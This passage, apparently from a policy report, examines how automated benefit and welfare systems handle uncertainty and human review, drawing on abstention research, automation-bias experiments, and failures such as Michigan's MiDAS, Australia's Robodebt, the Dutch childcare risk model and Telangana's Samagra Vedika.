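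| Parliamentary questions, step-by-step reasoning | 0.99 | 99.1% | 68.7% |
| Land records, first task | 0.99 | 2,702 pages | 99.3% |
| Jev, checking whether an answer is correct | 0.95 | 28.0% | 99.2% |
| Jev, comparing two responses | 0.95 | 38.2% | 86.7% |
| Jev, rating one response | 0.95 | 1.7% | 69.3% |

In the most striking case, the threshold withheld more than 98 percent of Jev's ratings, and nearly a third of the rest were still wrong. If a register entry gave only a system's threshold, readers would learn almost nothing about the system's errors or its reviewers' workload.

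### Telling a language model when to abstain

Designers of chatbots and other language-model systems can also put the threshold in the instructions. One version of such instructions, in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), gives the model 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.75 for "I don't know". As under Chow's rule, the model should answer only if its probability of being right is above 0.75.

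To test whether a model follows the rule, researchers also need to know how confident it was. They ask it the same question with an instruction never to abstain, then ask it how likely its answer is to be correct. A model that consistently followed the rule would abstain whenever that likelihood was below the threshold. As the paper's title indicates, a model can abstain without following the rule. It may say "I don't know" fairly often, but at a level of confidence unrelated to the threshold in its instructions. An office could not detect this by counting abstentions alone.

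*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives the model two worked examples, one answering that Paris is the capital of France and the other replying "IDK" when asked which number an unspecified person privately chose yesterday. The examples stay the same at every threshold, so the model has to infer how 0.6 differs from 0.9 from the number alone. Most doubtful cases in a public service fall between these extremes, such as whether a cousin who sleeps on the sofa counts as a member of the household.

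*When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) describes another approach, in which the model breaks a question into smaller pieces of information and assesses its own knowledge of each one before answering. This takes more computing, and the confidence still comes from the same model that gives the answer. The researchers call their thresholds "empirical operating points, not literal probabilities", and leave open whether a threshold chosen on one set of questions suits another. They also warn that a company hosting a model may change it without changing its name. A benefits office would therefore have to test the threshold on its own cases, and repeat the test regularly even if its supplier had announced no change.

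### Groups for whom the model is confidently wrong

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found that letting a system abstain when it is uncertain can improve its average accuracy while widening the accuracy gap between groups. For some groups, more abstention even lowered accuracy. The problem was worst when a model relied on a spurious correlation, a pattern that usually accompanies the right answer but has no real connection to it.

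Suppose a benefits model has learned that people with large regular bank deposits are not entitled to support. This works for most claimants, but not for those who collect the money for a village savings club. The bigger the club, the larger the deposits, and the more confident the model is when it wrongly judges a collector ineligible. Among 1,000 claimants, the model is right about 50 of the 100 collectors and 810 of the other 900 people. The office then lets the model decide only when it is confident. It now decides the cases of 50 collectors, 20 of them correctly, and 700 other claimants, 680 of them correctly. Accuracy on the cases it decides rises from 86 to 93 percent overall, but falls from 50 to 40 percent for collectors.

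The paper explains this with the margin, which measures the model's confidence and is positive when its answer is right and negative when it is wrong. If the model is wrong about most members of a group, most of that group's margins are negative, and keeping only the most confident answers can keep mostly errors. The researchers proved that, for symmetric distributions of margins, whether abstention steadily helps or steadily harms a group depends on the model's accuracy on that group without abstention and on whether the distribution has a shape they call left-log-concave. When they trained models to be about equally accurate across groups before any abstention, abstention improved accuracy for every group.

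These results cover only the cases the model decides. If the office's reviewers got 90 percent of the referred cases right, the final decisions would be correct for 65 percent of collectors and about 96 percent of the others. Both groups would be better off than before, but 30 collectors would still receive a wrong decision that no official had reviewed, and their only remedy would be to complain.

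Sargeant and colleagues returned to the problem in 2026 with a legal analysis, not a new experiment. They add that a model may be highly uncertain about a group because it is poorly calibrated, which developers could correct, rather than because there is real doubt about the group's members. They also question the assumption that officials decide uncertain cases better without the model's prediction. They prefer showing officials the prediction with a warning, but they also cite research in which people struggled to interpret information about uncertainty.

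### Officials and advice that contradicts the evidence

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite available evidence that it is wrong. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021) looked for it in three survey experiments in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants. In the first, participants received a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence and was attributed to either an algorithm or a human expert. They did not follow the algorithm more than the expert, so the researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

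This comparison measures only how much more people trust the algorithm than the expert. If participants wrongly followed both equally often, the experiment would show no automation bias, but the bad advice would still harm the teacher. As with the bank's fraud analyst, the better measure is the share of errors people catch.

The second experiment confirmed the result and varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc use the term "selective adherence" for this tendency to follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype. Again, whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person made no significant difference. A reviewer with this tendency could reject a fair number of wrong recommendations and still accept the ones that harm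 minorities.

Only the third experiment sampled civil servants, and it found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. The researchers ran it shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, and suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, that alertness might fade. Civil servants may also differ from the general public, and the experiment could not separate the two explanations. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares professionals and the public more directly, examining automation bias at the United States Military Academy and among the general public. It also examines the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice even when it is good.

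### Professionals and a discriminatory model

Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a model they knew could discriminate (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The researchers first recruited 528 people to act as applicants for jobs and loans. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they could repay borrowed money or keep it. The researchers trained models on the results to predict who would perform well. A "generic" model used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score. A "fair" model left out gender and nationality.

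Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. A third saw no AI recommendations, a third saw the fair model's, and a third saw the generic model's. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed. The researchers told those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

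The professionals followed the generic model as readily as others followed the fair one. Without AI, they tended to favour women and Germans. The fair model removed the preference for women but did not reduce the nationality bias. The generic model favoured men strongly and Germans slightly, and with its advice the professionals' choices turned against women and Italians.

Gaudeul and colleagues nevertheless describe their participants as averse to algorithms, because they followed neither model closely. Even when an applicant's overall grade was two points higher than the rival's, participants chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the recommendation. A model can still affect outcomes when people often ignore it. If its advice moves choices between two equal candidates from 50 to 55 percent in favour of men, it changes who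 gets the job in one case in 20, or 500 jobs across 10,000 appointments. An auditor who saw how often staff ignored the model might conclude that it had little influence.

The experiment provides less evidence about catching individual mistakes. Participants earned more for picking strong performers, not for preventing discrimination, and using gender and nationality made the generic model somewhat more accurate. In later interviews with 13 of the professionals, interviewees said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also wanted guidance on when to override a recommendation, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. An official who is supposed to protect claimants would presumably need clear instructions to do so, since a general power to override the model was not enough in this experiment.

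### When a fault changed the scores

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined real decisions and found more encouraging results. It studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a machine-learning model that scored each report from 1 to 20, based on the estimated likelihood that the authorities would later remove a child from home or that somebody would report the family again. If the removal score was 18 or higher, the system labelled the report a "mandatory" investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

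The county later discovered that database queries had been returning zeros in place of some real values, so workers had seen some wrong scores. The fault was in ordinary software, not in what the model had learned. The researchers recalculated the scores and compared them with those the workers had seen. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the launch.

Workers investigated 66 percent of the reports that the system labelled mandatory, but only 57 percent of those it labelled mandatory by mistake. They did better with scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 percent of the others. Social workers opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose scores were too low, compared with 15 percent of the other families in that range.

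The workers took some account of the model. They investigated about 45 percent of all reports both before and after its launch, but the share rose from 58 to 71 percent for reports that belonged in the mandatory group. The researchers did not find that workers followed these labels differently for Black and white children, or for poorer and richer neighbourhoods.

Still, more than half of the families with a mistaken mandatory label were investigated, and workers showed little sign of correcting overestimates outside the highest scores. They were better at finding children the model had missed than at sparing families it had wrongly flagged. Some of these investigations may have been right, because a score counted as wrong whenever correct data would have changed it, and the call itself could have contained a good reason to investigate.

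De-Arteaga and colleagues think several conditions helped. Workers could hear the allegations and look up the family's correct records, so they did not depend on the faulty inputs. They had time to do so, and many had learned the job before the model was introduced. The researchers could not test these explanations because the conditions did not vary. Staff who have only worked with a score might do worse. The study also cannot show how workers handle cases on which a system abstains, because the researchers excluded the 7.5 percent of reports for which the model had too little information to give a score.

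Their review of earlier research suggests why studies of human oversight disagree. Much of the evidence for automation bias comes from tasks with a knowable answer, such as reading cockpit warnings or diagnosing an illness. Evidence for algorithm aversion comes mostly from predictions of what people will do. The Dutch, European and Allegheny studies all involved predictions. Checking whether two photographs show the same person is closer to a diagnosis, so officials who review face matches or linked records may be more prone to automation bias than these studies suggest.

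### Green's objection and the replies

Green (2021) argues that governments rely on human oversight without evidence that people can provide it. He surveyed 41 oversight policies and found two flaws. The policies assign people tasks they are generally unable to perform, such as recognising when an algorithm is wrong. Because the policies assume people can do these tasks, they also make faulty systems look acceptable and let agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility for the harm those systems cause.

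Green would replace this with institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all, and support any proposed human oversight with empirical evidence. It could adopt the algorithm only after public review of the justification and democratic approval. The Allegheny study shows that people can sometimes correct a model, which counts against a sweeping version of Green's first claim. It also illustrates why he wants evidence beforehand. The researchers were able to measure how well the county's workers overrode wrong scores only because a fault had produced some.

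Defenders of human review reply that better working conditions would make it effective, and they often propose training. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), which summarises the Joint Research Centre's experiment, recommends training, clearer guidance on overrides, and giving decision-makers data on their own performance. The experiment did not test these measures. Other studies have tested training, but Green does not consider training or explanations of the algorithm's output a dependable solution. Sargeant and colleagues cite several studies in which explanations made people more likely to accept a model's answer whether or not it was correct.

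Experimental studies reviewed by De-Arteaga and colleagues found that time pressure and complex tasks can increase reliance on automated advice. This supports smaller caseloads, but a benefits office could not use it to determine whether twelve minutes per claim is enough.

The evidence on authority to override a model is less direct. Allegheny's workers needed a supervisor's approval to override the model, but they still declined to investigate about a third of the reports labelled mandatory. The county had no comparison group of workers who could override it freely or not at all. In controlled experiments, people were more willing to use an algorithm when they had some control over its output, which is a different benefit from catching its errors. In other experiments, making people answerable for their decisions reduced automation bias.

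An official could also record an independent judgment before seeing the model's answer. This is one kind of "cognitive forcing function", a step that makes people think before they accept advice. *To Trust or to Think*, a 2021 paper cited in *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions* (2024), found that such functions can reduce overreliance on AI. The method takes longer, because the official has to work through every case without help, but it produces a log of how often officials change their first judgment to match the model's answer. If they nearly always do so when the two differ, the model's role is in practice close to decisional.

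An office could measure its reviewers' performance directly by seeding the normal workload with test files that have known answers and wrong recommendations, then counting how many errors the reviewers caught. Laboratory experiments already use constructed cases, and the faulty scores in Allegheny accidentally created a similar test with real cases. Deliberately showing wrong scores for real reports of child abuse would be unethical, so an office would have to use invented or closed files. Reviewers might recognise these and take more care with them. None of the three main studies of reviewers discussed here tested whether seeded cases keep officials alert over months of ordinary work.

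### How a real caseload differs

Participants in the Joint Research Centre's experiment made 12 choices each. A benefits reviewer may make 40 decisions a day for years, and most of the model's recommendations will be right. If one recommendation in 50 is wrong, the reviewer sees about four errors among 200 cases in a five-day week. In the first Dutch experiment, the prediction always conflicted with other evidence. People who see errors that often may look for them more carefully than people who have just agreed with the model 60 times in a row.

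Officials also have different incentives from participants in experiments. A participant loses a little money by choosing badly, while an official, like the bank's fraud analyst, may find it safer to refuse. Without feedback on refused cases, officials also cannot easily tell whether they trust the model too much or too little.

Real officials have some advantages over the participants in these experiments. Participants in the hiring experiment saw a table of six characteristics and could not ask the applicants anything, while a real reviewer often can, or may consult a colleague. If access to other information helped the Allegheny call workers, as the study suggests, experiments that remove it may underestimate what a well-equipped office can do. They may be a fair guide to an office where reviewers see only a score and have 90 seconds to decide.

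Escalation also changes which cases people see. In the Dutch and European experiments, participants received advice whether or not the model was uncertain. A reviewer in an escalation queue receives only uncertain cases, knows they were escalated for that reason, and may see no recommendation. This could lead the reviewer to read more closely or to assume that every case is suspicious.

An office could test this with its own cases by showing reviewers the model's answer in a random half of the escalated cases and hiding it in the rest. Experienced staff would then independently recheck a sample from each half. If they also rechecked some cases that the model had decided alone, the office could estimate how many errors the system failed to flag and how many the reviewers failed to correct.

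## Court, inquiry and ombudsman records of failures

Courts, commissions of inquiry and ombudsmen can obtain evidence that registers and experiments lack, such as internal emails, legal advice and the results of re-examined cases. Together with journalists and campaigners, they have documented failures in benefit systems in Michigan, Australia, South Africa, the Netherlands and the Indian state of Telangana. Most of these systems followed fixed rules, and only the Dutch risk model and Telangana's record-linkage system learned from data.

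### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using MiDAS, a system that followed fixed rules to decide whether people had obtained benefits by fraud. When an employer's records conflicted with a claim, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account that the person no longer used, perhaps because they had found a job. If no answer arrived within ten days, MiDAS treated that as proof of guilt and recorded a finding of fraud.

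The agency set up MiDAS to decide these cases, so MiDAS's declared role was close to its effective one. It also had an enforcing role, because penalties followed automatically. InsuranceNewsNet's *'No remedy' for unemployed falsely accused by Michigan's fraud system* describes penalties of 400 percent, deductions from wages and seized tax refunds. At that rate, someone accused of wrongly receiving 1,000 dollars would owe 5,000 dollars in repayment and penalties. The agency also ran MiDAS over six years of earlier claims, so a person could face an accusation in 2014 about a claim from 2008.

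Claimants could appeal, but those who had missed the questionnaire could easily miss the notice of the finding too. Some would then have learned of the accusation only when the state took part of their pay.

The error rate depends on which cases are counted. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*, the state acknowledged that 93 percent of the fraud findings that no person had reviewed were wrong. In *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reported that it was reversing 47.5 percent of the cases it had re-examined that year, from a group of about 28,000. Michigan Building Trades reports that the completed review covered 62,784 cases against 49,910 people and reversed 85 percent of the accusations. That share is hard to reconcile with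 the agency's interim figures, and may apply only to the cases that MiDAS decided alone.

Claimants and their lawyers exposed the fault by suing the agency in 2015. They argued that the state had taken their money without due process, according to the State of Michigan's settlement announcement (2022). The agency's own review then supplied the figures. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* (2024) reports that the state later acknowledged it had failed to have a person check the computer's conclusions.

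The agency set aside 20.8 million dollars for refunds, which did not cover late fees or court charges that families had paid because they were short of money. Compensation came later, after the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that the claimants could seek damages. A judge approved a 20-million-dollar settlement in January 2024. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, reports that about 3,000 people share it, an average of roughly 6,700 dollars each before legal fees. Many others got nothing from it because only people whose money the state had first taken after a cut-off date could qualify (Michigan Public, 2022).

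### Australia's averaged incomes

From 2015, the Australian government used tax records to look for people who had been overpaid benefits, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax records gave earnings for the whole year. The software used simple arithmetic rather than machine learning, dividing the annual figure by 26 and comparing the result with what the person had reported.

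Suppose a cook earns 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and truthfully reports no income for the other 13 fortnights. Her annual income is 26,000 dollars, an average of 1,000 a fortnight. The software therefore counts 1,000 dollars of unreported income in each fortnight of unemployment, or 13,000 in all. Averaging is reliable only for people with steady earnings, and many people who claim unemployment benefits don't have them.

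The system had no figures for the cook's fortnightly income, so it used an average as an estimate. Officially, this was a starting point that she could correct. But she had to disprove it with payslips that might be several years old, and if she could not find them, the average became the basis of her debt.

People could appeal to a tribunal. In 2017, tribunal members set aside debts because averaging alone did not prove them, but the department neither challenged those decisions in court nor stopped using the method. An appeal could therefore correct one person's debt while the software kept making the same error for others.

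In its statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the Australian government said that the scheme had more than 500,000 victims and that earlier ministers had ignored repeated warnings from victims, public servants and legal experts. The statement came from the party that had replaced those ministers in office, but the Royal Commission, an independent public inquiry, also described suppressed concerns. In its responses to the inquiry, the government acknowledged failures in the checks that should have stopped the scheme much earlier.

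The scheme ended after the Federal Court found it unlawful in late 2019. In 2020, the government settled a class action, cancelled all debts based wholly or partly on averaging, and apologised. The Royal Commission did not report until July 2023, too late to prevent any of the debts. According to a summary by APRA (2024), Australia's banking regulator, the commission found that the scheme produced inaccurate results and broke the income rules in the Social Security Act.

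The government accepted all 56 recommendations, some only in principle. iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reports that the government would consider a legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them.

### South Africa's bank checks

South Africa introduced its Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for people with no income. It now pays 370 rand a month, about 23 US dollars. Software checks applicants' bank accounts and government records to see whether they have other money. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), an article by the legal scholar Mark Gaffley, explains that the software could treat any deposit as income, even a loan or money the applicant was holding for someone else. The income check it describes is a fixed rule, although the article discusses the case as a warning about AI.

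Regulations from April 2022 openly let the software decide many cases by treating its results as definitive. Suppose a woman's sister sends her 900 rand to buy medicine for their mother. The bank record shows the amount but not its purpose. An official could ask what the money was for, but the software counts it as income and refuses the grant.

The appeal did little to fix this. It was online only, and the regulations prevented applicants from introducing new evidence, so the woman could not rely on a letter from her sister.

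The number of recipients fell from 16 million to 5.6 million by 2022. These figures do not show how many refusals were wrong, because some people may not have managed to apply online and others may have had an income. Unlike Michigan, South Africa has not published a review of individual refusals that would separate these groups.

The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants took the government to court over the regulations in July 2023. In January 2025, the High Court declared several of the regulations unconstitutional and invalid, including those authorising the bank and database checks. The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal listed the case for 25 August 2026.

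### A change in the law that the software ignored

In another Australian system, software made part of the decision even though an official was involved. Under the Targeted Compliance Framework, job seekers face increasing penalties for missing required tasks such as appointments. At the last stage, they can lose at least four weeks of income. When someone misses a task at that stage, an official decides whether they had a reasonable excuse. If they didn't, the official records the failure, and software that follows fixed rules immediately cancels the payment.

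Until April 2022, the law required cancellation in this situation. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so officials had to consider whether cancellation was appropriate in the circumstances. For example, someone might have missed a morning appointment but arrived that afternoon. Neither the software nor the office procedures changed. The official still decided only whether there was an excuse, and the software cancelled the payment without anyone considering whether cancellation was appropriate.

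The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found these cancellations unlawful and traced the fault to a misunderstanding between the employment department's policy staff and its lawyers. The policy staff thought the lawyers knew about the automation, while the lawyers thought the policy staff understood the implications of the amendment, which was not designed to support automated decisions. Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, asked about the new wording and described a meeting as "critically important", but raised no further concerns after the department assured it that nothing would change. Later quality checks missed the problem because staff assumed the existing process was lawful.

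Outside lawyers noticed the error in September 2023 while advising the department on another matter. The department had draft legal advice by March 2024 but did not pause the cancellations until 4 July. It made no public announcement at the time and briefed the Ombudsman only in November.

By then, officials and software had made 985 unlawful cancellations, affecting 964 people. *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), the report of a second investigation by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, found that 46 percent of these people were First Nations Australians, compared with an average of 16 percent of people using the employment service. About a quarter of the 964 had a recorded vulnerability such as mental illness or homelessness.

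People could ask for a review, but the Ombudsman found that the information on how to ask was unclear and the written reasons for penalties were inadequate. By 1 December 2025, 604 people had received compensation totalling 872,964 Australian dollars, an average of about 1,445 each. The Ombudsman considered the process unfair because people had to find old records to claim further losses, even though the government had made the mistake. In its *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman’s report* (2025), the employment department (DEWR) accepted the recommendations that applied to it.

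### The Dutch risk score

The Dutch tax authority used a learned model to score applications for childcare benefit by how likely they were to contain errors. High-scoring files went to officials for review. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) examines this model, which used nationality as a risk factor. Officially, the score only selected files and a person decided what to do with them, but that person was not told why a file had scored highly.

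An official in this position knows that the file is suspicious but not which part to check. A foreign nationality might have raised the score even though every form was in order. British staff who check Universal Credit advances at least do not know that a model has flagged the request.

The financial ruin came from the fixed repayment rules, which the authority interpreted so strictly that a family might have to repay a whole year's allowance because of a small paperwork mistake. Parents could object, but they could not easily answer a suspicion when the official could not explain it to them.

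A childcare business could notice a pattern without knowing anything about the model. Dutch News' *Tax office accused of racial profiling in daycare fraud investigations* (2019) reports that a daycare centre in Almere and a childminding agency in Eindhoven complained to the Dutch data protection authority. Two news organisations then reported that the tax office might be using ethnic background to choose whom to investigate. The scandal brought down the government in January 2021, months before Amnesty published its analysis of the model.

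The data protection authority concluded that the tax office had processed data about nationality unlawfully and in a discriminatory way. According to Amnesty International (2021), the authority could not establish whether the tax office had processed data about ethnicity. Amnesty calls the practice racial profiling, arguing that nationality can be part of ethnicity.

The state has since cancelled debts and paid compensation, but similar systems remain in use. In Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024), the data protection authority said "very little has changed". NL Times (2026) reports that in May 2026 a commission urged the government to halt data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination.

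### Mistaken car owners in Telangana

Telangana does not give subsidised food to families that own a car. It identifies these families using Samagra Vedika, a system that links records from as many as 30 government databases. Amnesty International (2024) describes the usual steps in such record linkage. The software first groups records that could plausibly belong together, then uses a learned model to score how similar each pair is, and finally joins the pairs that seem to describe the same person. Amnesty could not complete its audit because it did not get access to the software, so the thresholds and error rates inside Samagra Vedika remain unknown.

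Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India’s Telangana* (2024) describes how officials refused Bismillah Bee's family a food card because of a wrong match. Her husband, Syed Ali, pulled a rickshaw, but the system wrongly matched him with Syed Hyder Ali, who owned a car. A similarity score would have indicated some doubt about the match, but officials treated it as fact.

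Samagra Vedika was officially advisory. Officials had to check its result before deciding, and could overrule it if they gave reasons and evidence. Like the bank's fraud analyst, they had less to explain if they followed the software. Bee eventually proved the error with help from a local charity, which found the car's registration number and its real owner. Officials admitted the mistake but then refused her again, saying her income was too high, which the investigation found was untrue.

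Between 2014 and 2019, the state cancelled more than 1.86 million food cards without notice. Samagra Vedika cannot account for all of these cancellations, because the state began using it for food cards only in 2016. The activist S. Q. Masood brought the cancellations to the Supreme Court of India, which in April 2022 ordered the state to verify all the cancelled cards through field visits (Supreme Court of India, 2022). *'You Cannot Cancel Before Verification'* (Chowdhury, 2022) reports that the judges objected to the state cancelling the cards before checking them.

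By July 2022, the state had processed 205,734 of the 491,899 applications for verification and approved 15,471, or 7.5 percent of those processed. The Pulitzer Center's article concludes that at least 7.5 percent of the cards were wrongly rejected, but the figure covers only the applications the state had processed. Wrongly excluded families were probably more likely to apply, so the rate among all cancelled cards would be lower. But some wronged families never applied, and officials could have repeated the original mistake, as they did with Bee.

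The Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Performance Audit of Direct Benefit Transfer Scheme ‘Aasara Pensions in Telangana’* (2023) found the opposite problem in the state's pensions. Over three years, the pension department paid 11.75 billion rupees to 202,294 people it had already marked as ineligible. The auditor wanted the department to remove these people immediately. But the department had marked them for reasons such as owning land or a car, and if some of those marks came from faulty record matching, immediate removal would repeat the mistake made with Bee.

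Telangana continued to rely on Samagra Vedika after the court order. In January 2024, The South First reported that the state was using it to check applications for new ration cards.

### How the cases compare

| Case and type | Declared role | Effective role | When information was doubtful | Route to a person | Exposed by | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS, rules | Decides fraud cases | Decisional and enforcing | Treated no reply as fraud | Appeal, if the person learned of the finding | Claimants' lawsuits; agency's review | Refunds; 20-million-dollar settlement for about 3,000 people |
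| Robodebt, rules | Finds possible overpayments for people to confirm | Decisional when people could not disprove the average | Filled gaps with average income | Correction by the debtor; tribunal appeal | Recipients and experts; court case | Debts cancelled; class action settled |
| South African grant, rules | Decisional under the regulations | Decisional | Counted deposits as income | Online appeal without new evidence | Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants; court papers | Rules declared invalid; government appealed |
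| Targeted Compliance Framework, rules | Carries out an official's decision | Decisional and enforcing on cancellation | Cancelled without considering circumstances | Review, poorly explained | Outside lawyers; Ombudsman's reports | Cancellations paused; compensation |
| Dutch risk model, learned | Selects files for review | Strong influence on who came under suspicion | Passed on a score without reasons | Objection to the tax authority | Childcare businesses; regulator's report | Debts cancelled; compensation |
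| Samagra Vedika, learned | Advisory, with reasons needed to disagree | Often decisional | Treated a probable match as a fact | Application to officials; court | Families, activists and journalists; court petition | Field checks of cancelled cards |

All six cases offered some way to reach a person, but those affected nearly always had to start the process themselves. None of the systems is known to have referred a decision to a person because its information was incomplete or doubtful. The Dutch model did send files to officials, but it selected them because they seemed risky, not because its assessment was uncertain.

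### Would earlier disclosure have exposed the faults?

Disclosure would probably have helped most in Michigan. MiDAS found people guilty of fraud if they did not answer a questionnaire, and nobody checked the finding. Publishing this would have alarmed any lawyer who represented unemployed people, and the prospect of publishing it might have made the agency reconsider. But the agency knew for nearly two years how the process worked and kept using it, so disclosure would have helped mainly by informing outsiders sooner.

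Writing the entry might have exposed the error in the Targeted Compliance Framework. If a form had asked who decided to cancel a payment, the policy staff might have answered "the software" and the lawyers "an official". If both had been required to approve the answer, they would have discovered that they disagreed. But policy staff completing the form alone could have written that an official decides whether there is a reasonable excuse, which is true and would have reassured most readers. Even after outside lawyers raised the problem, the department continued the cancellations for almost ten months.

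Robodebt is the clearest example of a method that did harm while critics were publicly explaining its flaws. Recipients, journalists and legal experts criticised its income averaging from early 2017. A register entry on the software's role and fallback behaviour would have told them little new. But they did not have the government's own legal advice, in which lawyers at the social services department had warned before the scheme began that averaging did not fit the law. A requirement to publish the legal basis might have forced ministers to confront that advice, though they could have published a confident statement and kept the advice secret.

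A defender of disclosure could reply that outside criticism is easier to dismiss than an official admission. If the department itself had declared that it could not calculate fortnightly income and was using an average instead, a court might have ruled against it before 2019. The South African case partly supports this argument, because the regulations stated the role of the automated checks and gave campaigners a clear rule to challenge. But the High Court ruled almost three years after those regulations took effect, and people with no income could not wait that long for a grant.

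In the Netherlands, declaring only the model's role would probably have misled readers. The description "selects applications for review by an official" is accurate but sounds harmless. Readers would also have needed to know that nationality affected the score and that the official did not see the reasons. If the tax authority had published its list of risk factors, the data protection authority could have objected before two childcare businesses noticed the pattern.

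Telangana had already publicised its system, and Amnesty International notes that India's national Economic Survey praised it in 2019. But a general description of record linkage could not have told Bee that the state had confused her husband with another man. A notice giving the car's registration number would have let her family challenge the match immediately, though the challenge would have succeeded only if officials accepted the evidence. The Reporters' Collective, which took part in the investigation, says that the state government knew about the errors and did not fix them.

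### Failures that leave no record

These cases do not show how often automated systems fail, because systems that work do not lead to public inquiries. They also exclude failures that nobody noticed, or that affected too few people to attract a lawyer or journalist. The cancellation error in Australia suggests there may be many such failures, since it affected fewer than 1,000 people and came to light because lawyers happened to be looking at a related question.

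The share of rule-based systems in these records is probably misleading too, because their errors are easier to find. A faulty rule treats everyone in the same situation alike, so one person's case can reveal the same error in thousands of others. Anyone who knew how Robodebt worked could repeat the division by 26 and see why it was wrong. A learned model may make different mistakes about different people, and an outsider usually needs access to the model or many of its decisions to find a pattern.

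Suppose 50 rule-based and 50 learned benefit systems have serious faults. If outsiders discover 40 percent of the faults in the rule-based systems but only 10 percent of those in the learned ones, the public record will contain 20 rule-based failures and 5 learned ones. Both types failed equally often, but a reader might conclude from the record that fixed rules are four times as dangerous. The real discovery rates are unknown. Public interest in AI may instead cause learned systems to be overrepresented, by encouraging journalists to look for them and to describe ordinary software as AI.

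What investigators can find depends heavily on their access to the system. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the machine-learning model that Rotterdam used to score welfare recipients for fraud only after public records requests and months of negotiations. Its experiments then showed how the model's scores put vulnerable groups under suspicion. Amnesty could not test the software in Telangana because it had no such access. If researchers had compared only the published results, Rotterdam's system would have looked worse simply because the city had been more open.

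Even a powerful inquiry can struggle to establish who knew what. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), which reproduces part of the Robodebt Royal Commission's findings, notes that the Australian government produced more than 958,000 documents and that 115 witnesses gave evidence. The Commission's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* explains that the inquiry still had to rely heavily on emails and briefings because direct evidence was so scarce. A claimant with a legal aid lawyer has far less chance of reconstructing what happened. Settlements can leave further gaps because they may end a case before a court has examined all the evidence.

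Auditors can miss wrongful refusals if they examine only people who receive a benefit. In Telangana, the auditor's team surveyed 480 pension recipients and found that 32 (about 7 percent) were ineligible by their own account. This is useful evidence that pensions went to ineligible people, partly because it does not depend on matching names across databases. But the survey could not detect wrongful refusals or cancellations, because it included only people receiving a pension. To estimate those errors, auditors would have to draw a second random sample from people whose applications were refused or whose pensions were cancelled, then visit them at home.

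## Surveys and appeal data on whether people use the routes

Many people affected by an automated decision never learn that software was involved. Leiden University's *Tools for public authorities to be more transparent about algorithmic profiling* (2025) describes a study by Anne Meuwese and Fatma Çapkurt, which found that Dutch public authorities tell citizens about algorithmic profiling too late, in too little detail, or not at all. Cases such as that of DUO, the Dutch student grants agency, prompted the study. DUO's checks on students who said they lived away from home had indirectly discriminated. A student who does not know that a profile selected her for a check has no reason to challenge the profile.

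### Who looks for a public record

A register does not solve this problem if the people affected never open it. In 2021 the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a British government body, commissioned several weeks of online discussions with members of the public. BritainThinks' *Complete transparency, complete simplicity* (2021) reports that participants had almost no idea that public bodies used algorithms. They wanted full information to be available and expected journalists and researchers to examine it for them. They would look at it themselves only if they had a problem. They thought letters, signs or local announcements were more likely to make a difference.

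Only 32 people completed the research, and they discussed parking, recruitment and policing, not benefits. For higher-risk uses, they wanted the people affected to receive a description of the algorithm, a statement of its purpose and a way to ask questions. Human oversight ranked sixth among the ten kinds of information they wanted available on request. None of the ten was specifically about what an algorithm does when it is uncertain.

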